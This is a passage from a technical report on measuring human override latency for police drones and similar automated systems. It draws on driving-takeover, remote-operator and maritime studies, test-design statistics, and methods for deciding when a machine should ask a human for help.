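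The extremes of that range may be unreliable. When Mäe tested the LED and the sensor without the car's camera or video link, the delay was 20 ms with one computer and 48 ms with two, which suggests that the two clocks disagreed by roughly 30 ms. The shortest video delay, 44 ms, is lower than the 48 ms measured without video, so clock error probably explains part of it.

The method could also understate long delays. The analysis matched each change on the screen with the most recent matching change of the LED, which usually came on every two seconds. A picture that arrived three seconds late would have matched a later flash and counted as one second late. Mäe noticed overlapping signals when the connection was poor and recommended longer intervals. Tests of police drones should use longer intervals too, because long delays are the dangerous ones.

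Mäe measured the command delay by comparing the console's log of pedal and steering movements with the car's log of what its brakes and wheels did. The delay averaged about 96 ms for braking and 294 ms for steering, which was slower partly because a safety limit slowed the wheels. These averages depend on how the analyst aligns the two logs, and the same braking data gave delays from 23 to 176 ms. The braking figure also excludes the time the car takes to slow down after the brakes respond. Mäe assumed a human reaction time of 300 ms rather than measuring it.

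NASA and university researchers have concentrated on the human part, in studies of how drone pilots respond to air traffic controllers. They call the whole interval the "measured response". *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Acceptability of Multiple UAS*, by Vu, Strybel and colleagues, defines the start and end of its four components, MR1 to MR4 (UAS stands for "unmanned aerial systems"). MR1 runs from the end of the controller's instruction to the start of the pilot's spoken reply, and MR2 from the same point to the start of the pilot's control input. MR3 runs from the end of that input until the aircraft begins to manoeuvre, and MR4 from then until the manoeuvre appears on the controller's radar.

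Adding the four components would give the wrong total. MR1 and MR2 start at the same moment, so the sum would count the wait for the reply twice. It would also leave out the time between the start and end of the input, and the time the aircraft needs to finish its manoeuvre.

*An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, reproduces a timeline that marks when the pilot opens the editing window, sends a first command, sends the final command and completes the manoeuvre. In the example, a controller tells the pilot to turn to a heading of 120 degrees, but the pilot first sends 110 by mistake. A log that stopped at the first command would record that mistake as the finished input.

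Fern and colleagues then adapted the timeline to alerts about nearby aircraft. This is closer to a police override, because the pilot must detect the threat, choose a manoeuvre and execute it, rather than follow an instruction. But they still start timing at the alert. If an intruder changes altitude at the last minute, or flies outside the range of the drone's sensors, part of the time budget is gone before the pilot can respond.

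Noticing is the hardest part to time. An eye tracker shows when the operator first looked at the right part of the screen, but people can look at a frozen picture without noticing that it is frozen. Noticing happens somewhere between that first look and the first input. Asking operators to call out as soon as they see something wrong would change how they watch. It is safer to report the time from the event's appearance on the screen to the first input as a single figure, and to label any finer division as an estimate.

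### A drone that needs 77 metres to stop

In this example, a police drone is flying at 12 metres per second towards a crane that its map doesn't show. Override latency is measured from the moment the crane comes into the camera's view and the drone fails to turn. All the durations in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts add up. Measured human intervention times vary a great deal.

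| Part | Assumed duration | Time since the event | Distance flown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video delay | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 4.8 m |
| Noticing | 2.5 s | 2.9 s | 34.8 m |
| Understanding and deciding | 2.0 s | 4.9 s | 58.8 m |
| Input | 0.6 s | 5.5 s | 66.0 m |
| Command delay | 0.2 s | 5.7 s | 68.4 m |
| Even braking to a hover | 1.5 s | 7.2 s | 77.4 m |

The drone travels about 68 metres before it begins to brake. If it then slows evenly from 12 metres per second to a stop in 1.5 seconds, its average speed is 6 metres per second and it travels another 9 metres. This is hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared. At half that rate, the drone would take 3 seconds and 18 metres to stop.

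Suppose the control station sounds an alarm two seconds after the event. The override latency could then be measured as 3.5 seconds from the alarm to the button press, 5.2 seconds from the alarm to the hover, 5.5 seconds from the event to the button press, or 7.2 seconds from the event to the hover. Only the 7.2-second figure covers the whole time the drone was in danger, and a supplier who quoted 3.5 seconds would be leaving out more than half of it.

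If the clock stops when the operator presses the button, even a collision can be recorded as a success. If the crane is 70 metres away, the drone would reach it in 5.8 seconds at full speed. The operator presses the button after 5.5 seconds, which seems to be in time. But the drone doesn't start to brake until it is 1.6 metres from the crane, and it hits the crane at almost 11 metres per second.

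The time budget should end at the same point as the latency. If the crane is 90 metres away, the drone must start braking within 6.75 seconds of the event to stop in time, and braking at that deadline would bring it to rest just short of the crane at 8.25 seconds. The latency of 7.2 seconds is measured to the hover, so it should be compared with 8.25 seconds. The drone stops with 12.6 metres to spare. Comparing 7.2 seconds with the 6.75-second braking deadline would wrongly count this as a failure, because the latency includes the braking time and the deadline does not.

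The example also shows which improvements would shorten the stopping distance most. Halving the video delay would cut it by 2.4 metres, and noticing the crane one second sooner would cut it by 12. If the operator paused the drone at the first sign of trouble, deciding in half a second instead of two, it would stop 18 metres sooner. That habit will also produce more unnecessary pauses, so a test has to count those too.

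### Putting faults into ordinary shifts

Operators who know that a fault is coming will watch for it, so a realistic test has to introduce faults without warning. The test shifts also have to be long and uneventful enough for attention to drift, because people become less sensitive to abnormal signals the longer they supervise a reliable system, as the review *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes.

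Fern and colleagues did part of this in their simulator. Twelve active-duty military drone pilots each flew four 37-minute trials. In each, eight aircraft would come too close if the pilot did nothing, and four others would trigger only a low-level alert. Meanwhile, the pilots answered questions in a chat window and worked through checklists for simulated malfunctions. These extra tasks address a limitation that Vu, Strybel and colleagues noted in an earlier set of reply times, which came from pilots who had nothing else to do. But eight conflicts in 37 minutes is roughly one every five minutes, which is enough to keep the pilots alert. A better test for police operators would spread one or two faults over a whole shift, although it would need far more hours to collect the same number of measurements.

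A police force could test operators by adding staged calls to a normal shift, with actors as suspects, officers who know about the exercise, and a safety pilot ready to take over the drone. It can't put a false identification into a live emergency, because officers might act on it. The operators should know that tests take place, but not when they will happen or what they will involve. Some of the simulated faults should raise no alarm, such as a tracking box that moves to another person, because a test in which every fault raises an alarm can't show whether operators notice problems on their own.

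The control station, the drone and the radio recorder need synchronised clocks. A 30 ms error like Mäe's hardly matters in a latency of 7.2 seconds, but it would distort a command delay of 0.2 seconds. Testers can check the clocks by recording the same flash or click on every device before and after the shift.

The tests should also cover different operators, at the start and end of a shift, in quiet and busy hours, and with other drones waiting for attention. Testers should also vary network conditions and measure the resulting delay instead of relying on the configured value. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) ran a remote-driving simulator with 25 participants and added 0, 100 or 300 ms of delay. They injected a steering movement, timed the round trip, and found that the system had a delay of 413 ms with nothing added. Participants in the conditions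 with added delay therefore experienced a total of roughly 500 to 700 ms.

They also varied the order of the driving scenarios so that participants couldn't learn what came next. A police test should vary the order of its faults for the same reason. It should also report results for hard conditions separately, because a few nights of poor radio coverage will barely change an average that includes a hundred easy afternoons.

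Some commands never arrive. Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, modelled response delay and the probability of a lost message as separate quantities. Testers should also log them separately, since a faster network can still drop messages. Override latency has to reflect both lost commands and cases where the operator never notices the need to intervene, because the result is the same for the person under the drone.

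### Percentiles, missed events and needless overrides

The mean is a poor summary of response times because most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow, which makes the mean longer than a typical response but far shorter than the slowest ones. Vu, Morales and colleagues cite recordings of conventional pilots answering air traffic controllers in *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller's Acceptability Ratings*. When told to avoid other traffic, the pilots took 3.31 seconds on average to start their reply, with a standard deviation of 4.80 seconds. No reply can take less than zero seconds, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that some waits were very long.

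Percentiles describe such data better. The median is the time within which half of the overrides are complete, and the 95th percentile is the time within which 95% are. A test report should give both, along with the slowest case and what happened in it. Adding the 95th percentiles of the separate parts does not give the 95th percentile of the total, because the slowest 5% of video delays and the slowest 5% of decisions usually belong to different events. A tester who wants that figure has to measure the total.

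In the same recordings, controllers had to repeat 12% of their commands, sometimes because the pilot had not answered. A failure to respond still gives some information about latency, even though there is no response to time. If an operator fails to react during a 60-second trial, the tester knows that the latency is longer than 60 seconds. Statisticians call this a censored observation rather than missing data.

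Suppose testers inject 20 faults with a time budget of 8 seconds. The operators override 17 within the budget and have not reacted to the other three when observation ends at 60 seconds. The correct success rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but dropping the three missed events would raise it to 100%. Recording them as exactly 60 seconds would give the right percentage but a false mean. The report should give the 95th percentile for this test as "more than 60 seconds".

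Trials that end before the budget runs out are harder to analyse. If a safety pilot takes the drone after 4 seconds, the trial can't show whether the operator would have acted by 8. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual method for such censored data, can combine trials that ended at different times. It includes each trial until it ends, and calculates the share of remaining trials that operators resolve at each moment.

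But the method assumes that the reason for ending a trial is unrelated to how the operator was doing. A safety pilot steps in when things look bad, so the estimate would be too favourable. The simplest remedy is to calculate the result twice, once counting the trials the pilot ended as failures and once counting them as successes. If the system passes only when they count as successes, the testers haven't shown that it is fast enough.

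An operator who stops the drone whenever anything looks suspicious would also score well on latency alone. Tests therefore need to include harmless events that look suspicious, like the four low-level alerts in each of Fern and colleagues' scenarios, and to report how often operators intervened in them. It is also useful to report the number of needless overrides per flight hour, because a police drone that pauses while following someone may lose them.

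### The chance of being in time

The central measure is P(L < B), the probability that the override latency L is shorter than the time budget B. In a test where every trial runs long enough, the estimate is the number of overrides made in time divided by the number of events that required one, including events nobody noticed.

A good median can hide a poor value of this probability. Imagine two control stations that each face 100 injected faults with a budget of 8 seconds. At the first, operators take a median of 4 seconds, but they are sometimes busy on another screen, and only 78 of the overrides are in time. At the second, the median is 6 seconds because the software asks for confirmation, yet 96 are in time. The first station looks faster and fails more than five times as often. (Even 100 trials leave some uncertainty about both percentages.)

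Budgets vary as well, so testers should compare each latency with the budget of the same event. Suppose half of all events allow 12 seconds and the other half only 4, while operators always take between 5 and 6. The average budget of 8 seconds is longer than every latency, but half of the overrides come too late.

Combining latencies measured on quiet shifts with budgets measured in real emergencies is also not enough, because it treats the two as unrelated. A chase through crowded streets leaves less time to prevent harm and gives the operator more to look at, so the slowest overrides may well occur in the events with the shortest budgets.

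Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a similar measure for software that defends computer networks. It is the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within a set time, given the software's level of authority at a given moment and the moment itself. Including the moment is useful for police forces too, because the probability differs between noon and 3 a.m. in a control room with three operators at noon and one at 3 a.m. The proposal is based on worked scenarios, and they have not measured the probability in practice.

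Under their default rule, human oversight passes if the 95th percentile of override latency is within the time allowed. If the time limit is fixed, this means at least 95% of overrides are in time. But they time the recovery to a safe state separately. If 95% of overrides and 95% of recoveries each meet their own limit, both could be in time in as few as 90% of events. A police force using this scheme would need to test the whole sequence as well as its parts.

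In one scenario, a security program mistakes a clock error for an attack, cancels the login credentials of an entire organisation, and only then alerts a supervisor. Even a supervisor who responds within a second has no chance of preventing the lockout.

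## How quickly and how reliably do people intervene?

When an automated car sounds an alarm, drivers take just under three seconds on average to touch the controls. Remote operators who were busy with something else have taken about ten seconds to decide, and ship captains summoned to the bridge in an emergency estimate that they need about three minutes. These figures all come from outside policing. Most are also measured from an alarm or a request, so they exclude any earlier time when a problem went unnoticed.

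### Drivers taking back control

Most of the evidence concerns drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the interval between an alarm or a hazard on the road and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times, one for each group or test condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car.

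Much of that range reflects how urgently the drivers had to act. In one experiment, participants who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Across studies that directly compared long and short time budgets, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when given the long ones. A slow average therefore doesn't prove that the drivers couldn't have acted sooner.

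Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how quickly drivers take control when nothing is urgent. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automated car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. Stanton warned designers to accommodate the whole range of drivers instead of the mean or median one.

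By a rough calculation, one driver in 20 would need more than about 5.3 seconds to take over, nearly twice the mean of 2.72 seconds. This assumes that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that the mean is about 12% longer than the median, as Zhang and colleagues found in 14 studies that reported both. Takeover times also varied more in groups with slower averages (correlation 0.82), so the tail is probably longer for difficult tasks.

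These figures don't include a miss rate, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to average. The 2.72-second figure also has little independent confirmation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a more recent review, gives the same mean and range, which suggests it relies on the same data. It also cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

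### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A driver can brake at the sound of an alarm without knowing what caused it. This is often good enough in a car, because slowing down is usually right and the driver can see the rest of the situation through the windscreen. Understanding the situation takes longer. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report on the UK government's website, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds in studies of drivers who had to rebuild their awareness of the road after a request. People register simple facts quickly, such as the presence of another car, but need longer for tasks that involve more thought.

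In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) argues that remote operators of automated vehicles will inevitably have poorer situation awareness than somebody inside the vehicle. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, cites emerging evidence that the remote operator's task is fundamentally different from driving inside the vehicle.

An operator who wasn't watching has missed what led up to the current picture. If a police operator opens a drone's video feed and sees one man running behind another, the picture alone doesn't show who is chasing whom, or which of them the emergency call was about. The operator can press "pause" within a second, but needs to know what happened earlier to judge whether pausing will prevent a mistake or lose a suspect.

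In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), researchers at Newcastle University timed both stages using a real 40-tonne truck that drove itself between a logistics site and Nissan's car plant in north-east England. At some points the truck needed a remote driver to decide whether it should go, and at others it stopped and needed the driver to take control. The driver either watched the truck continuously or read from a hand-held tablet.

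| Average time after the request | Watching | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First movement or spoken response | 2.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |

Drivers who were watching first moved less than halfway through the time they needed to decide. Reading delayed the first movement by 5.3 seconds and the decision by 4.2 seconds, so the whole delay arose before the driver moved. Part of it was the time needed to put the tablet down. The truck waited while the driver decided, which removed most of the pressure to hurry. The researchers note that few trained remote drivers were available, so the measurements need repeating with more people.

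The figures can still be used to check the earlier example of the police drone and the crane, where the drone had 8.25 seconds to come to rest. If the drone sent a request for help immediately, the assumed delays for video, command and braking would add 2.1 seconds to the operator's response time. An operator who was watching and took 6.1 seconds would stop the drone with 0.05 seconds to spare, but one who was reading would be more than four seconds too late. A police operator might react faster to a moving drone than to a stationary truck, but if the drone sent no request, the operator would also have to notice the crane.

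In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) tested 47 participants in a remote-driving simulator with different amounts of advance warning. Extra time helped most when the traffic scene was complex. A drone above a crowd should therefore probably alert its operator earlier than one above an empty car park.

### Captains called to the bridge

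A ship's captain may be asleep or at a meal when a junior officer asks for help, so the captain's position is closer to that of a police supervisor summoned from other work. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 experienced captains of crewed ships. The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively.

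These times are recollections rather than measurements, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a console would avoid. Captains recalled taking 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency and 3.1 in their most stressful one, although the time available fell from an average of 10.3 minutes to 8.1. Drivers react faster when a situation is urgent, but the captains apparently didn't. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to every call and find out how urgent it is only when they arrive. Experience made almost no difference to their estimates (correlation −0.007).

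In the most stressful cases, 27 out of 37 captains said the officer's handover was effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms. This is a reason for a police control room to have a colleague explain the problem aloud during a handover, starting with how much time is left.

### When the drone and the ground robot disagree

Police operators sometimes have to choose between conflicting sources of information. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) created such a conflict between a ground robot and a drone. The robot drove itself along a route while the drone flew about ten seconds ahead and filmed the path. Thirty-three participants watched video simulations showing both views. In one mission, the robot made every decision and the participants could not intervene. In the other, it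 stopped at possible obstacles and asked whether to continue on its own or hand over control.

In the analysed trials, the robot's camera always showed a clear path. The drone's earlier picture also showed a clear path in half of them, but showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the way in the other half. Participants took over in 31.8% of the trials with conflicting pictures and 7.6% of those with matching ones. Their decisions took 3.57 seconds on average (standard deviation 3.06) and were not significantly slower when the pictures conflicted.

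That last result is weak because of a mistake in the videos. They were supposed to show the drone's picture again when the robot asked for a decision, but most showed it four to seven seconds earlier, which gave participants time to make up their minds before timing began. This happened in every trial with conflicting pictures, but when the pictures matched, it happened only in the log scenes. The extra time could easily have hidden a delay caused by the conflict.

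The difference in takeovers is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on when timing started. But the path was clear in all these trials, so the takeovers were precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The students excluded the trials with a real obstacle from their analysis, so we can't tell from their results how often people would have missed one.

The experiment had other limits. The simulator wasn't ready for manual driving, so each trial ended as soon as the participant chose. Missions lasted about ten minutes and included no competing tasks. Most participants were young, and the students running the experiment already knew some of them. Two participants thought the drone was following the robot rather than flying ahead, which would make its picture newer instead of older. The thesis also reports that frequent drivers took about two seconds longer to decide, but this difference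 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was one of many group comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

The thesis lists 27 answers to whether participants would have preferred a system without the drone's view. Twenty-four wanted to keep the view, even though it had contradicted the robot in half the analysed trials. Many valued knowing early what lay ahead. Police operators may also want to keep a second source that is often wrong, and its errors will then cause some needless interventions.

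### What slows people down or stops them

Long, uneventful watching makes people miss events. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours. They had to notice when it occasionally made a double jump, and they missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

A police operator may wait through several quiet night shifts for the first serious fault. The takeover experiments hardly test how people respond after a wait like that. University of Southampton researchers prompted their drivers every 30 to 45 seconds. Bogg and Birrell ran 15-minute trials in which each vehicle produced an event that might need help about every ten minutes, or nearly one a minute with nine vehicles on the screen.

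Repetition also makes experimental times look better. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over. The rare emergency in a police control room resembles the first attempt more than the second. Their comparisons within studies also show how other conditions changed the average:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a device, compared with hands free | +1.33 s |
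| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic present, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Car gave a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Among the secondary tasks, those that involve holding something delay people much more than those that only require looking elsewhere. An operator who holds a phone or a radio handset may therefore lose more time than one who glances at a second screen. It is less clear whether mentally demanding tasks cause delays. Zhang and colleagues found no significant delay, while *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* lists them among the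 tasks most likely to slow drivers.

Automation bias can prevent an intervention altogether. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, those participants missed it more often than people who had no aid. Some also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their instruments and training. Both errors are possible with police software. A drone that has switched to tracking the wrong man may give no alert, or it may indicate that it is tracking normally.

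People don't always intervene, even when explicitly asked. Participants in Bogg and Birrell's simulation left roughly one in 12 of the vehicles' requests for help unanswered. They also made needless calls about vehicles that were only waiting, which the researchers attribute partly to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. Although operators can be too passive when a machine seems confident, they can also intervene unnecessarily when it is only slow.

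Poor video slows the operator's understanding even when the alarm arrives on time. Andersson and Othman point out that a low-resolution, wide-angle camera close to the ground makes downward slopes, holes and the depth of foliage hard to judge, but they did not vary the picture quality. The closest experimental evidence comes from Reisinger, who added sensor data to the video in some trials and found that participants did better on every measure. This supports the idea that a lack of visual information hinders remote operators, although it doesn't show how many seconds of delay a blurred or broken picture would cause.

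Operators who are unsure of their authority to intervene can take longer to act, and the usual measurements exclude this delay. In the Newcastle trial, timing began when the remote driver received authorisation to proceed, so the results did not include any wait for permission. A police drone pilot who has to ask a sergeant before abandoning a pursuit would also have to wait. None of these experiments compared operators who were free to act with operators who were unsure whether they could.

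Participants in the Chalmers thesis rated their responsibility for the mission at 3.85 out of 7 when the robot asked for their decisions and 2.94 when they could only watch, with no significant difference in mental workload. One participant, a professional drone developer, wanted to be able to intervene at any time instead of waiting for a request.

Hesitation may also delay the request itself. The captains most often named possible collisions as their most stressful calls, although they must have handled many before. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had called the captains too late. Reluctance to disturb a superior could cause such delays, but the survey can't establish whether it did.

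Drone pilots who need to avoid another aircraft in controlled airspace normally need an air traffic controller's agreement to leave their assigned route. Even the conventional pilots in the recordings cited earlier took more than three seconds on average to begin their reply. The technical standard for such drones from the US body RTCA addresses this with two levels of alert. At the lower level, the pilot has time to agree a manoeuvre with the controller, while at the higher level the pilot should act first and inform the controller afterwards. A police force could adopt the same rule and always let a pilot pause a drone or correct a report to officers without asking anyone.

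### What carries over to police work

The direction of these effects probably carries over to police work better than the number of seconds. Police operators are likely to be slower when they are holding something, weren't watching, or face a complicated scene. They will probably notice a sound sooner than a silent change on the screen. Their slowest responses will be much slower than their average, so a force should plan for those.

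The driving times look optimistic for police operators because the tasks differ. A driver's alarm concerns the vehicle's own path. The hazard is usually a visible object, braking or steering is usually the right response, and the driver learns within seconds whether it worked. A police operator may have to judge whether a stranger is the person a caller described, or whether someone reaching into a pocket intends to attack. A quick look can't settle intent, and the operator may not learn the answer until officers have stopped the person.

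The Chalmers experiment comes closest to police supervision because its participants had to weigh conflicting evidence, but they only had to judge whether a truck or some logs blocked a road. A wrong judgment about a person can lead to an arrest at gunpoint. Some operators will therefore check longer before they interrupt, while others will interrupt at the first doubt, and the driving studies can't show which response will be more common.

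Stopping the machine is also a smaller part of the job for someone supervising a police system than for a driver, and takeover times do not include the radio call that corrects the officers on the ground.

None of these studies tested police operators or timed an override in live police work. A force that used the 2.72-second average to plan for a mistaken identity would be assuming that the operator had already received a warning and only needed to press a pedal.

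## When should a machine pass an uncertain decision to a human, and how can that be tested?

Operators respond faster and more reliably when the machine requests help, so it should ask early about decisions it would get wrong or is not authorized to make, and otherwise avoid interrupting them. Researchers have tested several escalation methods, mostly on robot arms and in simulated buildings. None of the experiments described here involved police work.

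### What a confidence score leaves out

Suppose a caller describes a man in a red jacket and the drone's camera shows two. A confidence score usually reveals this ambiguity, because the software splits the score between the two men. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026) describes a drone that asks its operator when several objects fit an instruction, or when it can't determine something important to the task, such as whether smoke is safe to fly through.

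Unfamiliar conditions are harder to recognise from a confidence score. Many programs divide 100% among the available options, even if all of them are wrong. If the wanted man has left and two strangers remain, the program might still give one of them 95%. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that even leading general-purpose models do poorly on many drone perception tasks.

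Sensors can also disagree. A heat camera may show a person behind a hedge where an ordinary camera shows nobody. Averaging the two readings makes the conflict look like ordinary uncertainty, and relying on one camera hides it. The software has to compare the readings directly to detect the conflict.

A machine's confidence in what it has observed doesn't determine whether it has the authority to act. A drone may be 99% confident that a man climbed into a particular back garden, but it still needs permission to film there. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts permission rules in a separate program that checks each action the robot proposes, whatever the robot's own model has concluded. In simulation, this program blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

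A robot may also interpret an instruction correctly but be unable to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate this problem from ambiguity because a short question can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but somebody has to take the controls when the robot can't do the task. In their method, software predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model (a program that processes images and text together) picks the best match or "none of the above". Without calibration, the model sometimes picked a faulty movement when it should have rejected them all.

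### When asking costs less than acting

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, below which the machine asks. Let p be the probability that the machine's choice is right, C the cost of a mistake and A the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so the machine should ask when

(1 − p) × C > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A/C.

Suppose a drone may be following the wrong person. If the harm of leading officers to the wrong person is scored at 50, and the burden of asking the operator to check is scored at 2 on the same scale, the drone should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − 2/50, or 96%. At 90% confidence, acting would have an expected harm of 5, so asking is better. At 98%, the expected harm falls to 1, so the drone should act without asking.

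The police force, not the supplier, should decide how much weight each outcome gets, because this is a value judgement. If a mistake has a weight of 500 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 99.6%.

Suppose the software reports 97% confidence in cases where it is right only 85% of the time. It doesn't pass these decisions to a human, because 97% is above the threshold. The reported confidence implies an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 per decision, but the real figure is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, which is 5.5 more than the loss of 2 from consulting a human. In 100 such cases, the drone leads officers to the wrong man about 15 times, for a total loss of 750, compared with 200 for consulting a human every time.

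The developers can correct the score by collecting past cases marked 97% and replacing that number with the share that were right. They also need to check how they obtain the score. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of getting confidence scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 500 artificial target images. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of the confidence scores differed substantially. A police force therefore can't infer from a product's accuracy that its threshold will work.

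The formula also assumes that the human always answers correctly. If the operator is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from asking is A + h × C, and the threshold falls to 1 − A/C − h. If the operator is wrong 5% of the time, the drone should ask only below 91%. At 15%, the expected loss from asking is 9.5, compared with 7.5 from acting at 85% accuracy. An operator could easily be wrong that often when working from the same blurred picture as the software. If time allows, the drone should get a better view before it asks.

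### Unfamiliar scenes and learned requests

A separate check for unfamiliar input can catch some problems that the confidence score misses. A neural network converts each picture in a reference set into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. The software then measures how far a new picture's list is from the nearest lists in the set. The developers choose a limit that, say, 99% of other familiar pictures stay within, and the machine passes the decision to a human when a new picture exceeds it.

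A check for unusual images may detect snow or a broken lens. But the system can still interpret an unusual image correctly or make a mistake on an ordinary one. The check could request human review of an oddly painted bus, yet miss a mistake about a stranger in a red jacket on a familiar street.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared this kind of signal with a learned one. Their simulated robot arm looked up recorded demonstrations before each movement. They trained a small network to predict how far the robot's movement would differ from that of an "expert", which was another trained program rather than a person. The robot requested help when the predicted difference was too large.

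| When the robot asked | Tasks completed | Decision points with a request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the picture differed from the demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the learned network predicted a large difference | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The learned signal did best, and random requests at the same rate produced less than a third of the improvement it did. But the robot still made requests at about half of its decision points, which would overwhelm a police operator.

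Another approach, learning to defer, also takes the human's ability into account. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described a version in 2018. The training data contain the input, the right answer and the human's answer for each past case. The software learns where the human does better and passes only those cases to the human. In the formula above, this means estimating both p and h for each decision.

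The result depends on operators resembling the people in the training data. A new recruit or a tired operator may make mistakes in different cases from those people. The method also needs past decisions with known correct answers, and a police force may never learn whether a man its drone lost track of was the one officers were looking for.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold on a raw score comes with no guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) provides one for robots that plan with a language model, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then removes the implausible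 options. If one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The method uses past cases to determine what counts as plausible. For example, a police force might have 99 recorded scenes in which it knows who the right person was.

1. For each scene, subtract the software's confidence in the right person from 1. A high score means the software did badly.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. To include the right person at least 90% of the time, take the 90th score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
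3. In a new scene, keep everyone with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.
4. Let the drone continue if exactly one person remains. Otherwise, it asks.

If the software gives four people probabilities of 62%, 25%, 8% and 5%, two remain as candidates and the drone passes the decision to a human. If the probabilities are 91%, 5%, 3% and 1%, only one candidate remains and the drone continues.

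The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because a worse model leaves more options and generates more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues tested the older GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, it still met its target for choosing the right plan, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

In a food-sorting test with a real robot arm, the target was 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but a person had to help in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it failed to carry out some correct plans.

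The guarantee that the robot will complete its task assumes that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object, that the human answers correctly, and that new scenes come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

A 90% guarantee applies to all scenes taken together, so the drone can be wrong in more than 10% of those it handles alone. Suppose it continues alone in 40 scenes out of 100 and passes the other 60 to a human. Under the guarantee, the right person may be missing from the list in ten of the 100 scenes. If all ten are among the 40, the drone follows the wrong person in a quarter of the scenes it handles alone.

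*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) adapted the method to longer tasks and tested it on programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings. When the programs were calibrated on individual steps with a target of 90%, one program's lists of possible moves contained the correct move at only 85.4% of steps in new buildings. The steps of a route depend on each other, so they don't count as separate examples. *ENCP* instead takes one score from the worst step of each route, much as Ren and colleagues did for short sequences. This raised the figure to 96.5%, but the average list grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7, and longer lists lead to more requests for human help.

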